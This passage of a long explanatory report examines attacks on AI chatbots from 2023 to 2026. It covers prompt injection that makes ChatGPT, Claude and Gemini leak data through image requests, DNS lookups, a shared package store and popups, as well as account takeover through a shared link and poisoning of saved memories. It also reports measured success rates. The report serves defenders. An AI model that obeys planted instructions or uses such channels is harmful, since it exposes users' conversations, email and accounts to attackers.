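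Nor would 16 extra requests stand out much in a Deep Research session that may open pages for half an hour.

The attack can fail when it needs to request the same address twice. Browsers cache images, meaning they keep copies of those recently loaded, and may show a copy instead of requesting the image again, so the second "l" in "hello" might never reach the attacker. Tenable noticed something similar in ChatGPT's browsing tool, which answered a second question about a page without visiting the page again. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger proposes that OpenAI do this deliberately, by storing each page for a few minutes or forbidding ChatGPT from visiting the same address twice in a session.

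The table shows what a strict limit of one visit per address would do. The longer message uses the same 37 characters.

| What the attacker wants | Addresses prepared | Requests needed | Possible with one visit per address? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-digit number, digits sent in order | 10 | 16 | No, at least six requests would be repeats |
| 16-digit number with position markers | 160 | 16 | Yes |
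| 1,000-character message, sent in order | 37 | 1,000 | No |
| The same message, using a larger code | 1,000 | About 520 | No, some codes would almost certainly recur |
| The same message with position markers | 37,000 | 1,000 | Yes |

Without the limit, 37 addresses are enough for a message of any length, but with it the attacker needs more addresses for every additional character. That would make whole emails much harder to steal. It would do almost nothing to protect the card number, because addresses with position markers never repeat within a stretch of text. Rehberger also expects limited leaks to remain possible. A limit that applies to one session also resets when the next one begins.

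### Only addresses that are already public

On January 28, 2026, OpenAI described a stricter rule. ChatGPT may load an address automatically only if an independent crawler, a program that explores the public web as a search engine does, has already recorded that exact address. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address it found on its own very probably does not contain anything a user told ChatGPT.

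OpenAI says it considered allowing only well-known sites, but many of those forward visitors elsewhere, so a request can pass a check on the first site and still end up with an attacker, as happened with Tenable's Bing links. OpenAI also worried that a short list of approved sites would produce constant false alarms and teach people to click through warnings without reading them.

The new rule also produces false alarms. A hotel's booking page for particular dates often has those dates in its address, and no crawler is likely to have recorded that exact address, so it looks much like one carrying stolen data. When an address is not in the index, ChatGPT either looks for another website or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. The warning displays the address, which helps if the stolen data is readable there, but a coded string like the one in ShadowLeak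 would mean little to most people.

If applied to every request, the rule would have stopped ShadowLeak and Rehberger's storage-account attack, because no public page had the stolen data in its address. It is much less effective against ZombieAgent, because an attacker who doesn't know the secret can still publish an address for every possible answer and wait for the crawler to visit them. That takes two pages for a yes-or-no question and 160 for the card number.

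OpenAI guarantees protection only against "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself", and adds that this does not make a page's content trustworthy or stop a site from deceiving the user. Read narrowly, the guarantee does not cover ready-made addresses, because the secret is in the sequence of requests rather than in any single address. OpenAI acknowledges in its accompanying technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, that an attacker could use a separate address for each letter, as Rehberger notes in his review.

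Rehberger, who first reported the flaw almost three years earlier, calls the rule a significant improvement. He thinks it makes attacks more complicated but doesn't solve the problem. He is less impressed by the requirement that addresses be in OpenAI's index, because anyone with a fairly large website or blog probably has 36 indexed pages already. A determined attacker could get thousands of addresses indexed and use a prompt injection to tell the model what each one means. Rehberger also worries that some OpenAI developers won't know about the rule and will build features without it.

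He also mentions an exception. As he understands it, ChatGPT treats an address as safe for the rest of a chat if the user typed it in a message. That makes sense, since people who paste a link usually want ChatGPT to open it. But Samoilenko's trick in 2023 was to get people to paste text they had not read, and ChatGPT might treat a list of addresses hidden in such text as safe.

### Attacks since January 2026

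Permiso published ChatGPhish in May 2026, four months after OpenAI described the rule. Besides the fake account notice, its researchers got ChatGPT to load images they controlled whenever it displayed a summary of their page. One image was stored in an Amazon storage account, and another loaded through a link shortener, a service that forwards visitors from a short address to a longer one.

Permiso reports that its server received the user's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), browser type and the exact time of the request, and in some cases the page the request came from. Permiso described this to OpenAI as a data leak. It is much milder than the earlier leaks because the researchers did not extract any text from the conversation. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) notes that the issue does not compromise ChatGPT itself.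 Permiso thinks attackers would mainly use it for reconnaissance, to confirm that a particular person has read a particular page through ChatGPT before preparing a more serious attack.

The public-index rule could not have prevented this, because every request reveals roughly who made it and when, even if the address contains nothing private. Permiso's report doesn't establish why the images loaded at all. The crawler may already have found their addresses, since one of Permiso's test pages was a public project on GitHub, or the check may not have covered this kind of summary. In either case, an attacker whose page can make ChatGPT load several images of their choosing could in principle use them to spell out private data, as Tenable did, though Permiso did not try this.

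One of the images was a QR code containing the address of the attacker's site. The user sees the code in ChatGPT's answer, scans it with a phone and lands on the site. The address never appears as text on the computer, so it bypasses the browser's warnings and the company's filters. This is phishing rather than exfiltration, but it starts with the same automatic loading of an image.

The closest parallel to ZombieAgent in 2026 involved Anthropic's Claude. Claude's tool for fetching web pages was restricted to addresses that the user had entered or that its companion search tool had returned, a design Willison had admired, but it could also follow links in pages it had already fetched. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, describes how Ayush Paul used these links to lead Claude through a site letter by letter until it had given away the user's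 name, home city and employer. Because the site generated new links during the attack, Paul didn't need to prepare a long list of addresses, and a limit of one visit per address would not have stopped him. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it removed the tool's ability to follow links in fetched pages.

Some evidence suggests that ChatGPT now resists such attacks better than its underlying model would alone. *The Framing Gap* (August 2026) placed a secret in a model's context, told the model to protect it and then had the model read hostile content. The attacks extracted the secret in up to 100% of attempts on a model accessed directly through OpenAI's programming interface, but failed in all 48 valid trials on ChatGPT. The results do not show which part of the product made the difference. Zero successes in 48 trials is also consistent with a true success rate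 of up to about 6%.

In the same study, telling the model to keep the secret made little difference. The more successful attacks, which presented the theft as part of the task, worked 32% of the time with the confidentiality instruction and 38% without it, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode avoids the problem of ready-made addresses by having ChatGPT read stored copies of web pages instead of requesting the live ones. A page's owner receives no request, so they can't learn anything from which pages ChatGPT opened or how many. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI was rolling the mode out to personal accounts, including free ones, by July 2026. Users who turn it on lose access to live web pages and so can't look up current information such as today's hotel prices.

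## How data leaves through the software around the model

OpenAI's rules on web addresses apply when ChatGPT displays a link or an image, or opens a page. In 2026 researchers found four ways to get data out of ChatGPT that those rules did not stop. Two used the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code, and two used a feature that previews web pages the model has written. In all four cases, the boundary that failed was part of ordinary software, of a kind that attackers were breaking long before chatbots existed.

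An attacker can deceive the model into misusing an ability it is supposed to have, such as reading the user's email. An attacker can also exploit a flaw in the software around the model, so that a component allows something its makers meant it to prevent. Many attacks do both. One way to separate the two is to ask whether the attack would still work if nobody could fool the model.

### Domain names as a way out of the sandbox

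The pasted prompt and the fake doctor that Check Point demonstrated in March 2026 both relied on a gap in the code sandbox. The sandbox blocked ordinary connections to outside servers, as OpenAI had promised, but it could still look up domain names.

Before a computer can connect to a website, it has to look up the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS). It sends the site's name to a server called a resolver. If the resolver doesn't have the answer, it queries other servers until it reaches the one responsible for that domain, which the domain's owner controls. If a program looks up a name that starts with a patient's surname and ends in a domain an attacker owns, the attacker's server receives the whole name, including the surname, even if the program never connects to the attacker's site.

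The sandbox therefore had no direct contact with the attacker. The resolvers carried the data out as part of their normal work. According to Check Point Research, the text had to be encoded in characters that domain names allow and split into pieces short enough to fit, with one lookup per piece. The attacker's server collected the names and reassembled the text. Network engineers have known about this technique, called DNS tunneling, for decades.

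It can also carry far more than ZombieAgent's ready-made addresses, which conveyed about five bits per request. A domain name can have up to 253 characters. If 200 of them carry data, at five bits each, a single lookup conveys 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of ordinary text. A page of medical notes with 3,000 characters would take 24 lookups. (Check Point does not report what speed it reached.)

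The attacker needed a domain, a server and a way to get the instructions to the victim. Check Point suggests that a prompt advertised as a trick for unlocking paid features would work especially well. People who expect a hack are less likely to be put off by long, strange blocks of text.

The attacker's server could also use this channel to send short commands into the sandbox by putting them in its answers to the lookups. A program in the sandbox ran them and returned the results through the same channel. This gave the attacker a remote shell, a way to run commands in the sandbox from a distance. Neither the commands nor the results passed through the model, so its safety training could not block them. Check Point does not report reaching other users' files this way.

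The attack needed the model to set up the channel, so a model that nobody could fool would have stopped it at the start. This model was fooled partly because, as Check Point explains, it assumed that the sandbox could not send data out and so did not recognize the lookups as a transfer that it should resist or ask the user about.

The same assumption probably explains why ChatGPT denied having sent the patient's data anywhere. A chatbot answers that kind of question from what it has learned about its own software, and ChatGPT had no log of network traffic to check, so asking it whether it has leaked anything is a poor test.

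Check Point's report does not explain how OpenAI closed the channel. The usual remedy is to let a sandbox look up only a few approved names, or none. According to The Hacker News (2026), there is no evidence that anyone used the channel maliciously.

Check Point, which sells AI security products, concludes on its blog that AI "requires an independent security layer on top". A layer that inspected prompts might have helped here, but equipment monitoring the customer's own network would not have detected either the lookups or ShadowLeak.

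### A shared clipboard between accounts

ChatGPT's sandbox is a container, an isolated environment that OpenAI creates to run one user's code. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes how all the custom GPTs one person used shared the same container, so each could read or overwrite the others' files. OpenAI fixed this in May 2024. Different users still had separate containers at that time, but in September 2026 Check Point showed that data could cross from one user's account to another's.

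The weak point was a service for installing software. Most programs rely on packages of ready-made code that other people have published online. ChatGPT's containers can't download packages from the internet, so OpenAI provided them from an internal store built with Artifactory. Containers from every account used the same store, which seems reasonable because the packages are public and everyone wants the same ones.

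Artifactory also lets users attach notes, called properties, to stored files. *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* (Divya, 2026) explains that the credentials a container used to fetch packages also allowed it to read and write these notes. A container in one account could therefore leave text on a package file for a container in another account to read, which Check Point called a "shared clipboard". TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that the researchers confirmed this with two accounts and split longer data across several notes.

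To exploit the flaw, the attacker first had to get an instruction into the victim's ChatGPT. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026) lists three ways: a prompt the victim pastes, a shared conversation the victim opens and continues, and a custom GPT. The instruction told ChatGPT to check the package store for commands, and the attacker left one there from another account. When the victim next sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it but also read the command, looked up emails in the victim's Gmail and wrote them to the store for the attacker to collect.

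This had several advantages for an attacker. The planted text didn't need to mention Gmail or theft, so a filter would have had less to find. The attacker could decide later what to steal, and needed only a ChatGPT account, not a server. The stolen email went from one part of OpenAI's systems to another, without ChatGPT opening or displaying a suspicious address.

The victim's only clue was a "Talked to Gmail" label that ChatGPT displayed afterwards, too late to prevent anything. Someone who often uses ChatGPT with Gmail might well ignore it. According to eSecurity Planet, OpenAI offers an "Always ask" setting that requires approval before a connected app acts, but in Check Point's demonstration the victim had no opportunity to approve or refuse.

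The example used email, but an attacker might have been able to take anything the session could reach, possibly including Google Drive, Microsoft Teams, GitHub, uploaded files and past chats.

The attack needed both a deceived model and a flaw in the software around it. Persuasion got ChatGPT to read the mailbox, but ChatGPT could deliver the contents to a stranger's account only because containers could do more than download from the package store. The store alone would not have exposed anyone's email, because a deceived model had to put it there first. Check Point describes the manipulated chatbot as a "coerced insider" that "only needs to be persuaded" to misuse its legitimate access. TechRadar takes this to mean that the attack relied on persuasion instead of a vulnerability, which overlooks the package store's role.

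OpenAI told Check Point that it had shut down the package store, and the channel was already closed when the report came out. ChatGPT's code may still need packages, and any replacement for the store has to prevent one account from writing things that another can read. Check Point warns that other companies' assistants may have the same design.

### A popup that got around Lockdown Mode

In February 2026 ChatGPT gained a preview for web pages. If a user asks for a small game or a calculator, the model writes it in HTML, and ChatGPT can display it as a working page inside the conversation. The page can contain programs, and a stranger may have influenced what the model wrote, so ChatGPT puts the preview in a frame, a page within a page that the browser can confine. The frame kept the preview away from the app's cookies and stored data, and ChatGPT asked the user before the preview could contact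 an outside site.

Popup windows were the exception. In The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), Eli Smadja, Check Point's head of research, says the frame's settings allowed popups and let them escape the restrictions on the page that opened them. ChatGPT tried to compensate by intercepting attempts to open a window.

ChatGPT replaced the browser's command for opening windows with its own version, which asked for the user's approval. But the replacement affected only the page where ChatGPT had made it. A page can create another frame inside itself, and the new frame comes with the browser's original command. The attacker could use that frame to open a popup without the user's approval. Neither the preview's restrictions nor Lockdown Mode, OpenAI's optional setting for limiting outbound requests, applied to the popup.

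*Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (Duggan, 2026) describes the four attacks that Check Point demonstrated. The attacker could start from a malicious prompt, a custom GPT or a shared chat. The most serious attack worked in ChatGPT Classic, a desktop app where the popup opened without a click. A custom GPT could send the entire chat history to an attacker while the user talked to it. Check Point counts this as zero-click, although the user must first open the attacker's GPT.

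The other three attacks used the popup to mislead the user. One showed a fake ChatGPT update, with the real ChatGPT icon, that delivered malware. In the desktop app, the user had to click to download it. In a web browser, the download could start automatically, even for someone without an account who opened a shared chat. Another attack signed the user out and showed a login page that the attacker controlled. The last could show any other scam in a window that appeared to belong to ChatGPT.

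Whether the attacker had to deceive the model depends on the attack. The preview could not read the rest of the app, so to steal a chat history the GPT presumably had to put the conversation into the page it was writing, which a model that nobody could fool would refuse to do. When the fake update arrived in a shared chat, the attacker deceived the user and didn't need the victim's model, because the page was already written.

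On September 18 OpenAI removed both popup permissions from the outer frame. Check Point retested the technique and found that it no longer worked. The change is more robust than the protection it replaced, because the browser now blocks the popups itself, whatever the page does. Microsoft's 2023 fix for images in Bing Chat was robust for the same reason.

Duggan adds that Check Point reported no attacks on real users and did not say how long the permissions had been in place. It is also unknown how many people had Lockdown Mode on, though they are presumably the users a data leak would harm most.

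### Taking over an account with a shared link

On October 18, a month after a fix removed the preview's popup permissions, researchers at the security company Parameter reported a way to use the preview to take over a ChatGPT account. The victim only had to open a link to a shared conversation.

Browsers don't let a page from one site read a page from another. ChatGPT loads previews from a separate web address, so the browser treats the preview as a different site and stops it from reading the signed-in ChatGPT page around it. The two pages can still exchange messages, which Goyal (2026), in *Do the Math*, compares to a mail slot in a locked door. This is safe as long as the page receiving a message checks who sent it.

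Parameter's attack had four steps:

1. The shared conversation contained an interactive graph. To draw it, ChatGPT loaded a library called MathLive into its main page. MathLive includes an on-screen keyboard for mathematical symbols, and it accepted messages about that keyboard from any sender.
2. A preview in the same conversation sent two messages. One supplied a new keyboard layout, which MathLive allowed to contain HTML. The other told MathLive to show the keyboard.
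3. MathLive put the attacker's HTML into the main ChatGPT page. Browsers don't run scripts that arrive in this way, so the HTML created a new frame instead. Because the main page had created the frame, the browser treated it as part of chatgpt.com, and nothing confined it.
4. ChatGPT's page loads scripts only from certain sites, but YouTube is one of them. An address on YouTube repeated part of the request in its response, in a form that browsers run as a script. The attacker's program could therefore arrive from a site that ChatGPT trusted.

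The program then ran in the victim's browser with all the powers of the ChatGPT website. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *ChatGPT* that the program read the session token, the code that proves a user has signed in. It listed the victim's recent chats, opened one that the victim had never shared and sent part of it to a server the researchers controlled. Willison (2026) notes in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* that the data left through an image request, the same route that Samoilenko and Rehberger had found in 2023.

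The program could also use every function the website uses, so Parameter concluded that it could do anything the victim could do with the account, not just read data.

Parameter's first version of the attack was impractical because the victim had to connect an app that the researchers controlled. They then tried putting the preview in an attached file, but when they shared the conversation, ChatGPT kept the attachment and dropped the graph, so there was no MathLive to receive the messages. The attack became practical when they put both the graph and the preview directly into the conversation.

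The most reliable version required the victim to open the link and click ChatGPT's Preview button. The researchers later made the preview open by itself, and the program ran about four and a half seconds after the page loaded. They repeated this three times in a separate account, which is too few to estimate how often it would fail.

The attacker had earlier used ChatGPT to write the hostile page, and the victim's browser only had to display a saved conversation for the attack to work. Because the attack did not involve the victim's model, a model that nobody could fool would have left the victim just as exposed. Web programmers call this kind of flaw cross-site scripting and have been dealing with it since around 2000.

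OpenAI reproduced the attack and gave it its most serious rating. By October 26, both versions of the ChatGPT website then in use rejected the messages to MathLive, according to The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026). Blocking those messages was the right fix, because if OpenAI had only stopped trusting YouTube, the attacker's program would have failed but a stranger could still have put HTML into the main page, perhaps to display a fake login form. Parameter tested the theft on separate accounts rather than on real users, and did not report that anyone else had used the flaw.

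### Features that become unsafe in combination

Each of these attacks combined features that had seemed safe on their own. The one that used a graph and a preview needed both in the same conversation, because the preview could not reach the main page without the graph.

| Attack | Safe on its own | Also safe on its own | Would a model that nobody could fool have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-name channel | Code that can read private files but can't connect to the internet | Looking up domain names | Yes |
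| Shared clipboard | A separate container for each account | Notes on files in a package store | Yes |
| Popup from a preview | Popups that need the user's approval | Pages that contain further frames | Only the theft of chat history |
| Account takeover | A graph that loads MathLive | A preview that can send messages | No |

Such combinations are hard to find in advance because there are so many. A product with 20 features has 190 possible pairs, and adding one more feature creates 20 new pairs. Parameter's attack needed a third element, the trust in YouTube, and 20 features can form 1,140 groups of three. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, but testing each feature by itself doesn't cover any of them, and different teams may have built the two features in a dangerous pair.

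Outside code makes this harder. ChatGPT's programmers wanted a library that draws graphs, but it also brought in MathLive's keyboard, which accepts messages. MathLive's programmers presumably did not expect the keyboard to share a page with programs written by strangers.

Hacktron, which makes a tool for finding security flaws, found a similar pair in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. Atlas gave OpenAI's own websites access to powerful internal functions that browsers normally keep away from web pages. This was safe only if none of those sites had a cross-site scripting flaw. After searching for several days, the researchers found one on OpenAI's forum site, in code that handled messages between pages.

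### Why these flaws are easier to repair than prompt injection

Once someone has found a bug like these, programmers can usually identify the rule the software should have enforced and enforce it, for example by removing a permission, checking a sender or switching off a service. The fix is also easy to test. Check Point only had to retry its popup and see whether the browser opened the window. Fixes for prompt injection are harder to test, because an attack that has failed many times may still work on the next attempt.

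OpenAI also cannot fix prompt injection by adding a single rule, because a chatbot that ignored all instructions in what it read would be much less useful. eSecurity Planet quotes OpenAI as saying it is "unlikely to ever be fully solved".

Repairing the software doesn't necessarily make the product safe, because a fix removes one route and another may be nearby. Check Point told The Hacker News that its popup and Parameter's takeover were different vulnerabilities in the same component, so the September repair could have fully worked and still left the preview open to attack in October.

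OpenAI closed the routes that the two sandbox attacks used to send data out, but those fixes did not make the model any less likely to follow an attacker's instructions. An instruction that got ChatGPT to search a mailbox in September might still do so, though the attacker could no longer use the package store to receive the results. Anyone who finds a new route out can reuse the rest of the attack. Check Point came close to doing this itself. Its March and September attacks both began with a pasted prompt or a custom GPT, and they differed mainly in how the data left.

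ChatGPT also runs largely on OpenAI's own servers, so the company could close all four holes without asking users to install anything. Open WebUI, a chat interface that organizations run on their own computers, is harder to update. It recently had a flaw much like Parameter's. When a mathematical formula in a message crashed its display library in a particular way, Open WebUI put the formula's source into the page as HTML, and any script hidden there ran in the browser of whoever viewed the chat. An attacker could steal the viewer's session token and, if the viewer was an administrator, take over that account. Rapid7 lists the flaw as fixed in version 0.11.0, but the fix protects only organizations that have installed that version.

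## How an attack persists after the conversation ends

An attacker who breaks into a computer usually wants to keep access after the owner restarts it. MITRE, a US nonprofit that maintains a widely used catalog of attack techniques, defines persistence as keeping access across restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. A common method is to add a program to the list of programs that run at startup. Antivirus software can look for that program, and erasing the disk normally removes it.

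An attack on a chatbot can persist without leaving any code on a device if the attacker's text stays somewhere the chatbot will read again. How long it lasts depends on where the text is stored and what makes the chatbot read it.

The planted instructions may be in the conversation itself. In Tenable's conversation injection, ChatGPT reread them with every new message. A new chat started without them, so this is only a weak form of persistence, but a user who reopens the old chat a month later brings the instructions back. Saved memory lasts longer because the software adds it to new conversations automatically. Instructions in a connected mailbox or a stored file come back whenever the chatbot reads that email or file again. An attacker can also build a custom assistant, such as Check Point's fake doctor. The builder's instructions load every time someone opens the assistant, and the user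 can't edit them.

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, distinguish persistence that depends on the chatbot retrieving the planted text from persistence that doesn't. An instruction planted in an old email about invoices may have no effect until the chatbot retrieves that email, which could take months. An instruction planted in a memory that always loads can affect the chatbot's next answer, whatever the user asks about.

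MITRE also lists ways to persist in an account. For example, an intruder can give another account lasting permission to read the victim's email, which leaves nothing on the victim's laptop. A poisoned memory, one that an attacker has planted or altered, is more like this than like a startup program. It is stored on the vendor's servers and tied to the account, so reinstalling the app or buying a new computer does not remove it.

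### SpAIware

OpenAI launched saved memories in April 2024, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 post about how the feature has developed. The next month Rehberger reported that a web page could make ChatGPT save false memories about its user, which OpenAI classed as a safety issue rather than a security one. In June he sent OpenAI a version that also stole data. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes the attack, which worked in ChatGPT's app for Mac computers:

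1. The user asked ChatGPT to look at an untrusted web page or document.
2. Instructions there made ChatGPT save a new memory. Instead of a fact about the user, it contained an order to send out the user's conversations.
3. ChatGPT's software added this memory to every new conversation.
4. As the user chatted, ChatGPT displayed invisible images whose addresses carried the user's messages and its own replies to Rehberger's server.

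A one-time theft gets whatever the chatbot can reach that day, but SpAIware also collected what the user wrote afterward. If someone opened a page containing the attack in June, the attacker could still have been receiving their messages in August, including questions about a divorce.

The images loaded because the Mac app, like the iPhone app before it, launched without the url_safe check. The Android app also launched without it, although Rehberger had warned about the gap in December 2023. In July 2024 the instructions on his test page stopped working, but he found a way around that. OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September.

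The fix stopped the app from sending data out through images, but web pages could still write memories, as Embrace The Red pointed out at the time. A hostile page could therefore still plant an entry that changed ChatGPT's answers.

### Tenable's memory injection

In 2025 Tenable achieved much the same result on the ChatGPT website, which did have url_safe. As in Tenable's conversation injection, instructions from a web page reached ChatGPT through SearchGPT's answer, but this time they made ChatGPT save a memory. According to Tenable, the memory recorded that the user wanted every response to leak private information. ChatGPT then leaked it in every conversation, using the Bing links that got past url_safe.

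Memory is a good place for such an order because it is meant to hold preferences about how ChatGPT answers. A user who likes emojis doesn't want to ask for them every time, so ChatGPT has to apply the preference without checking. An order to end every reply with certain images looks much like one of these preferences.

Tenable demonstrated this attack on GPT-4o but not on GPT-5, though it did demonstrate some of its other attacks on GPT-5. Like SpAIware, the attack relied on web pages being able to write to memory, which the 2024 fix had not prevented.

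### ZombieAgent and the stored rule

When Radware's Zvika Babo reported ZombieAgent in September 2025, OpenAI had two protections against this kind of attack. ChatGPT could not use connectors and memory in the same chat, so a hostile email could not save anything to memory. ChatGPT also would not open an attacker's web addresses if they came from memory.

Radware found that the first protection stopped ChatGPT from using a connector and then memory, but not from reading its memory and then using a connector. Files that the user shared could also still change memories, so the attack began with a file whose instructions saved two rules in ChatGPT's memory. Every time the user sent a message, one rule made ChatGPT look in the user's mailbox for an email with a particular subject line and do what the email said. The other made ChatGPT save any sensitive information the user mentioned.

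The attacker's email contained the ready-made web addresses that ChatGPT used to spell out private data. The addresses also avoided the second protection because they came from the mailbox rather than from memory. From then on, ChatGPT read its memory and carried out the theft before answering the user's question.

Because the attack was split between memory and mailbox, the attacker could presumably also change the instructions by sending a new email with the same subject line, without getting the victim to share another file. In ordinary malware this is called command and control, and Rehberger had pointed out in 2024 that a poisoned memory could in principle provide it.

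Radware also showed that an attacker could do harm through ChatGPT's memory without stealing anything. Its researchers altered the stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful medical advice.

Another version of the attack could spread to other people. The email made ChatGPT collect addresses from the user's inbox and leak them to the attacker's server, which automatically sent the same email to each address. Blocking ChatGPT from sending email would not have stopped the spread, because the server sent the messages.

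If each inbox yields 20 addresses, the attack grows only if it succeeds with more than one recipient in 20. To succeed, the email has to get past the recipient's spam filter, and the recipient must have connected their mailbox to ChatGPT and then use it for email. That may be unlikely among the public but is more plausible in a company that has given ChatGPT to all its staff. Radware demonstrated the technique but does not report an outbreak.

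### Gemini and the delayed trigger

Google had also tried to keep untrusted text away from memory. Gemini generally did not use certain sensitive tools, apparently including the memory tool, while it was processing an outside document. In February 2025 Rehberger showed that an attacker could get around this restriction by making Gemini delay using the tool.

Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes a test in which Rehberger uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked Gemini for a summary. Hidden instructions in the document made Gemini end the summary with a request to save certain facts if the user replied with a common word such as "yes" or "no", and an offer to tell the user more. When Rehberger accepted the offer, Gemini treated the save as his own request and recorded that he was 102 years old and believed the Earth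 was flat. It later gave 102 as his age.

Google's protection applied while Gemini was reading the document, but Gemini saved the memory later, while answering an ordinary message from its user. Nassi, Cohen and Yair, who studied other attacks on Gemini, describe this as the attacker first poisoning the conversation and then using it to poison the long-term memory.

Rehberger had discovered the delay technique in November 2023 while testing Bard, as Gemini was then called, according to Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*. Techzine reports that Google responded to the earlier attacks by restricting the links Gemini could display, but did not address the delay technique because nobody knew of another way to get the data out. SafeBreach (2026) describes using the technique later, when Google's defenses stopped an injection from immediately activating an unrelated agent.

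Google judged the memory attack unlikely and its impact low. Users had a chance to spot it, because when Gemini saved something it displayed a notice with a link to the list of saved information. Rehberger accepted that such attacks might be rare but argued that the effect on an individual could still be significant. He recommended that Gemini ask the user before saving any memory.

### A forged request to ChatGPT

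In October 2025 LayerX, a browser security company, reported a way to write to ChatGPT's memory without getting the model to read a hostile document. The attack used cross-site request forgery, an old method of attacking websites. When people sign in to a site, their browser stores proof of the sign-in and attaches it to later requests to that site. A page on another site can sometimes make the browser send a request the attacker chose, and the first site accepts it as the user's own.

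In LayerX's attack, a user signed in to ChatGPT clicked a link to a hostile page, which sent a request that added instructions to the user's ChatGPT memory. Better resistance to prompt injection might not have prevented this step, but the attack still needed the model to follow the instructions later. When the user in the demonstration asked ChatGPT to write a program, it added code that downloaded something from the attacker's server and gave a mild, easily missed warning.

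LayerX presented this as a flaw in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, although it affected ChatGPT users on any browser. LayerX considers Atlas users more exposed because they are signed in to ChatGPT by default, and because Atlas stopped only about 6% of the 103 malicious pages in LayerX's test, compared with about 47% for Chrome and 53% for Edge. LayerX withheld the technical details so that attackers could not copy the method, which also makes its claims hard to check.

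The planted memory was tied to the user's account, so someone who clicked the link on a home laptop could have received the attacker's code the next day in a program written at work.

### How often memory poisoning works

Demonstrations by vendors and researchers show that a poisoned memory can work but give little indication of how often. Several academic groups measured the success rate in 2026. Their results range from almost zero to almost 100%, partly because they count different things. For the attack to succeed, the chatbot has to save the memory, retrieve it in a later conversation and act on it.

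In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested each step on six models. They made 700 test cases by pairing false memories with documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. One language model proposed versions of the attack, and another criticized the failures. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories about matters such as the user's beliefs and preferences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64%. Of the memories meant to change what the assistant did with its tools, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%. A simpler attack that used a fake user review got GPT-5.5 to save only 4% of the first kind, so the attacker's skill matters a lot.

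The false memories mostly had an effect when a later question was on a related topic. The software retrieved the memory at least 90% of the time for related questions, compared with 3% to 18% for unrelated ones. Pulipaka and colleagues also estimated how often the whole attack would succeed, from planting the memory to its taking effect. On related topics, the estimated success rate was 41% to 74% for beliefs and preferences and 3% to 66% for actions, depending on the model. On unrelated topics, it was never more than 5%.

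The researchers also tried 25 attacks on the normal ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 of the 25 planted the memory on each site. This is good evidence that the problem exists outside the laboratory. It doesn't show that 96% of all such attacks would succeed, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked in their experiments.

How the software retrieves memories also affects how often a poisoned memory influences later sessions. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, ran 3,240 test cases on two AI agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, using the same model for both. HERMES puts its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, much as ChatGPT does with saved memories. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Once saved, a poisoned memory influenced a later session 65% of the time on HERMES and 17% on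 OpenClaw. HERMES also saved poisoned memories more often (67% against 34%), which Dash and colleagues attribute to its looser rules about what to remember.

The tests included delayed triggers like the one Rehberger used on Gemini. These got a memory saved in 68% of cases on OpenClaw, while a direct order to remember something succeeded in 18%. But the memories planted by delayed triggers were less likely to affect a later session. Multiplying the rate at which memories were saved by the rate at which they affected a later session gives a success rate for the whole attack of about 9% with a delayed trigger and 8% with a direct order. The delayed trigger did clearly better on HERMES, at about 70% against 37%. All these figures come from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, so other models might behave differently.

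Long-time users may be harder to attack because a planted memory has to compete with many real ones. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five memory systems, using 155 series of up to 60 tasks. Each run included one poisoned tool result, such as a document or message. When memory started out empty and the tasks were all of one type, such as banking, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs. Tuning the attack to each memory system raised this to 30% to 71%.

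Yang and colleagues then filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations before planting anything. The attack affected about 5% of later tasks at most, and none in Letta, one of the five systems. But in Memora, another of the five, the attack still worked at least once in 45% of runs, because a low rate per task adds up over many tasks.

Letta keeps a core memory that is always in the model's context. In an earlier test with several types of task, the attack faded over time in the other four systems, but in Letta it affected about 15% of tasks throughout. When 50 conversations were already stored, the planted text mostly failed to last in Letta's memory. A memory that always loads may therefore be hard to poison once it is full, but retain any planted text that gets in.

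How software stores memories also affects how vulnerable it is. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that attacks on ten undefended agents succeeded in 55% to 67% of cases. Systems that stored text verbatim were the most vulnerable. Splitting the text into separate facts made systems more robust because it diluted the attacker's message.

All these rates depend on the test conditions. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) criticizes an earlier study that reported a success rate above 95% for planting memories, because most of its tests used idealized settings.

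### Is a false memory a compromise?

An attacker can plant a false memory that leaks no data, as with the altered medical history. One could argue that this is just another wrong answer, because chatbots often make mistakes and ChatGPT may save a misunderstanding without any attack.

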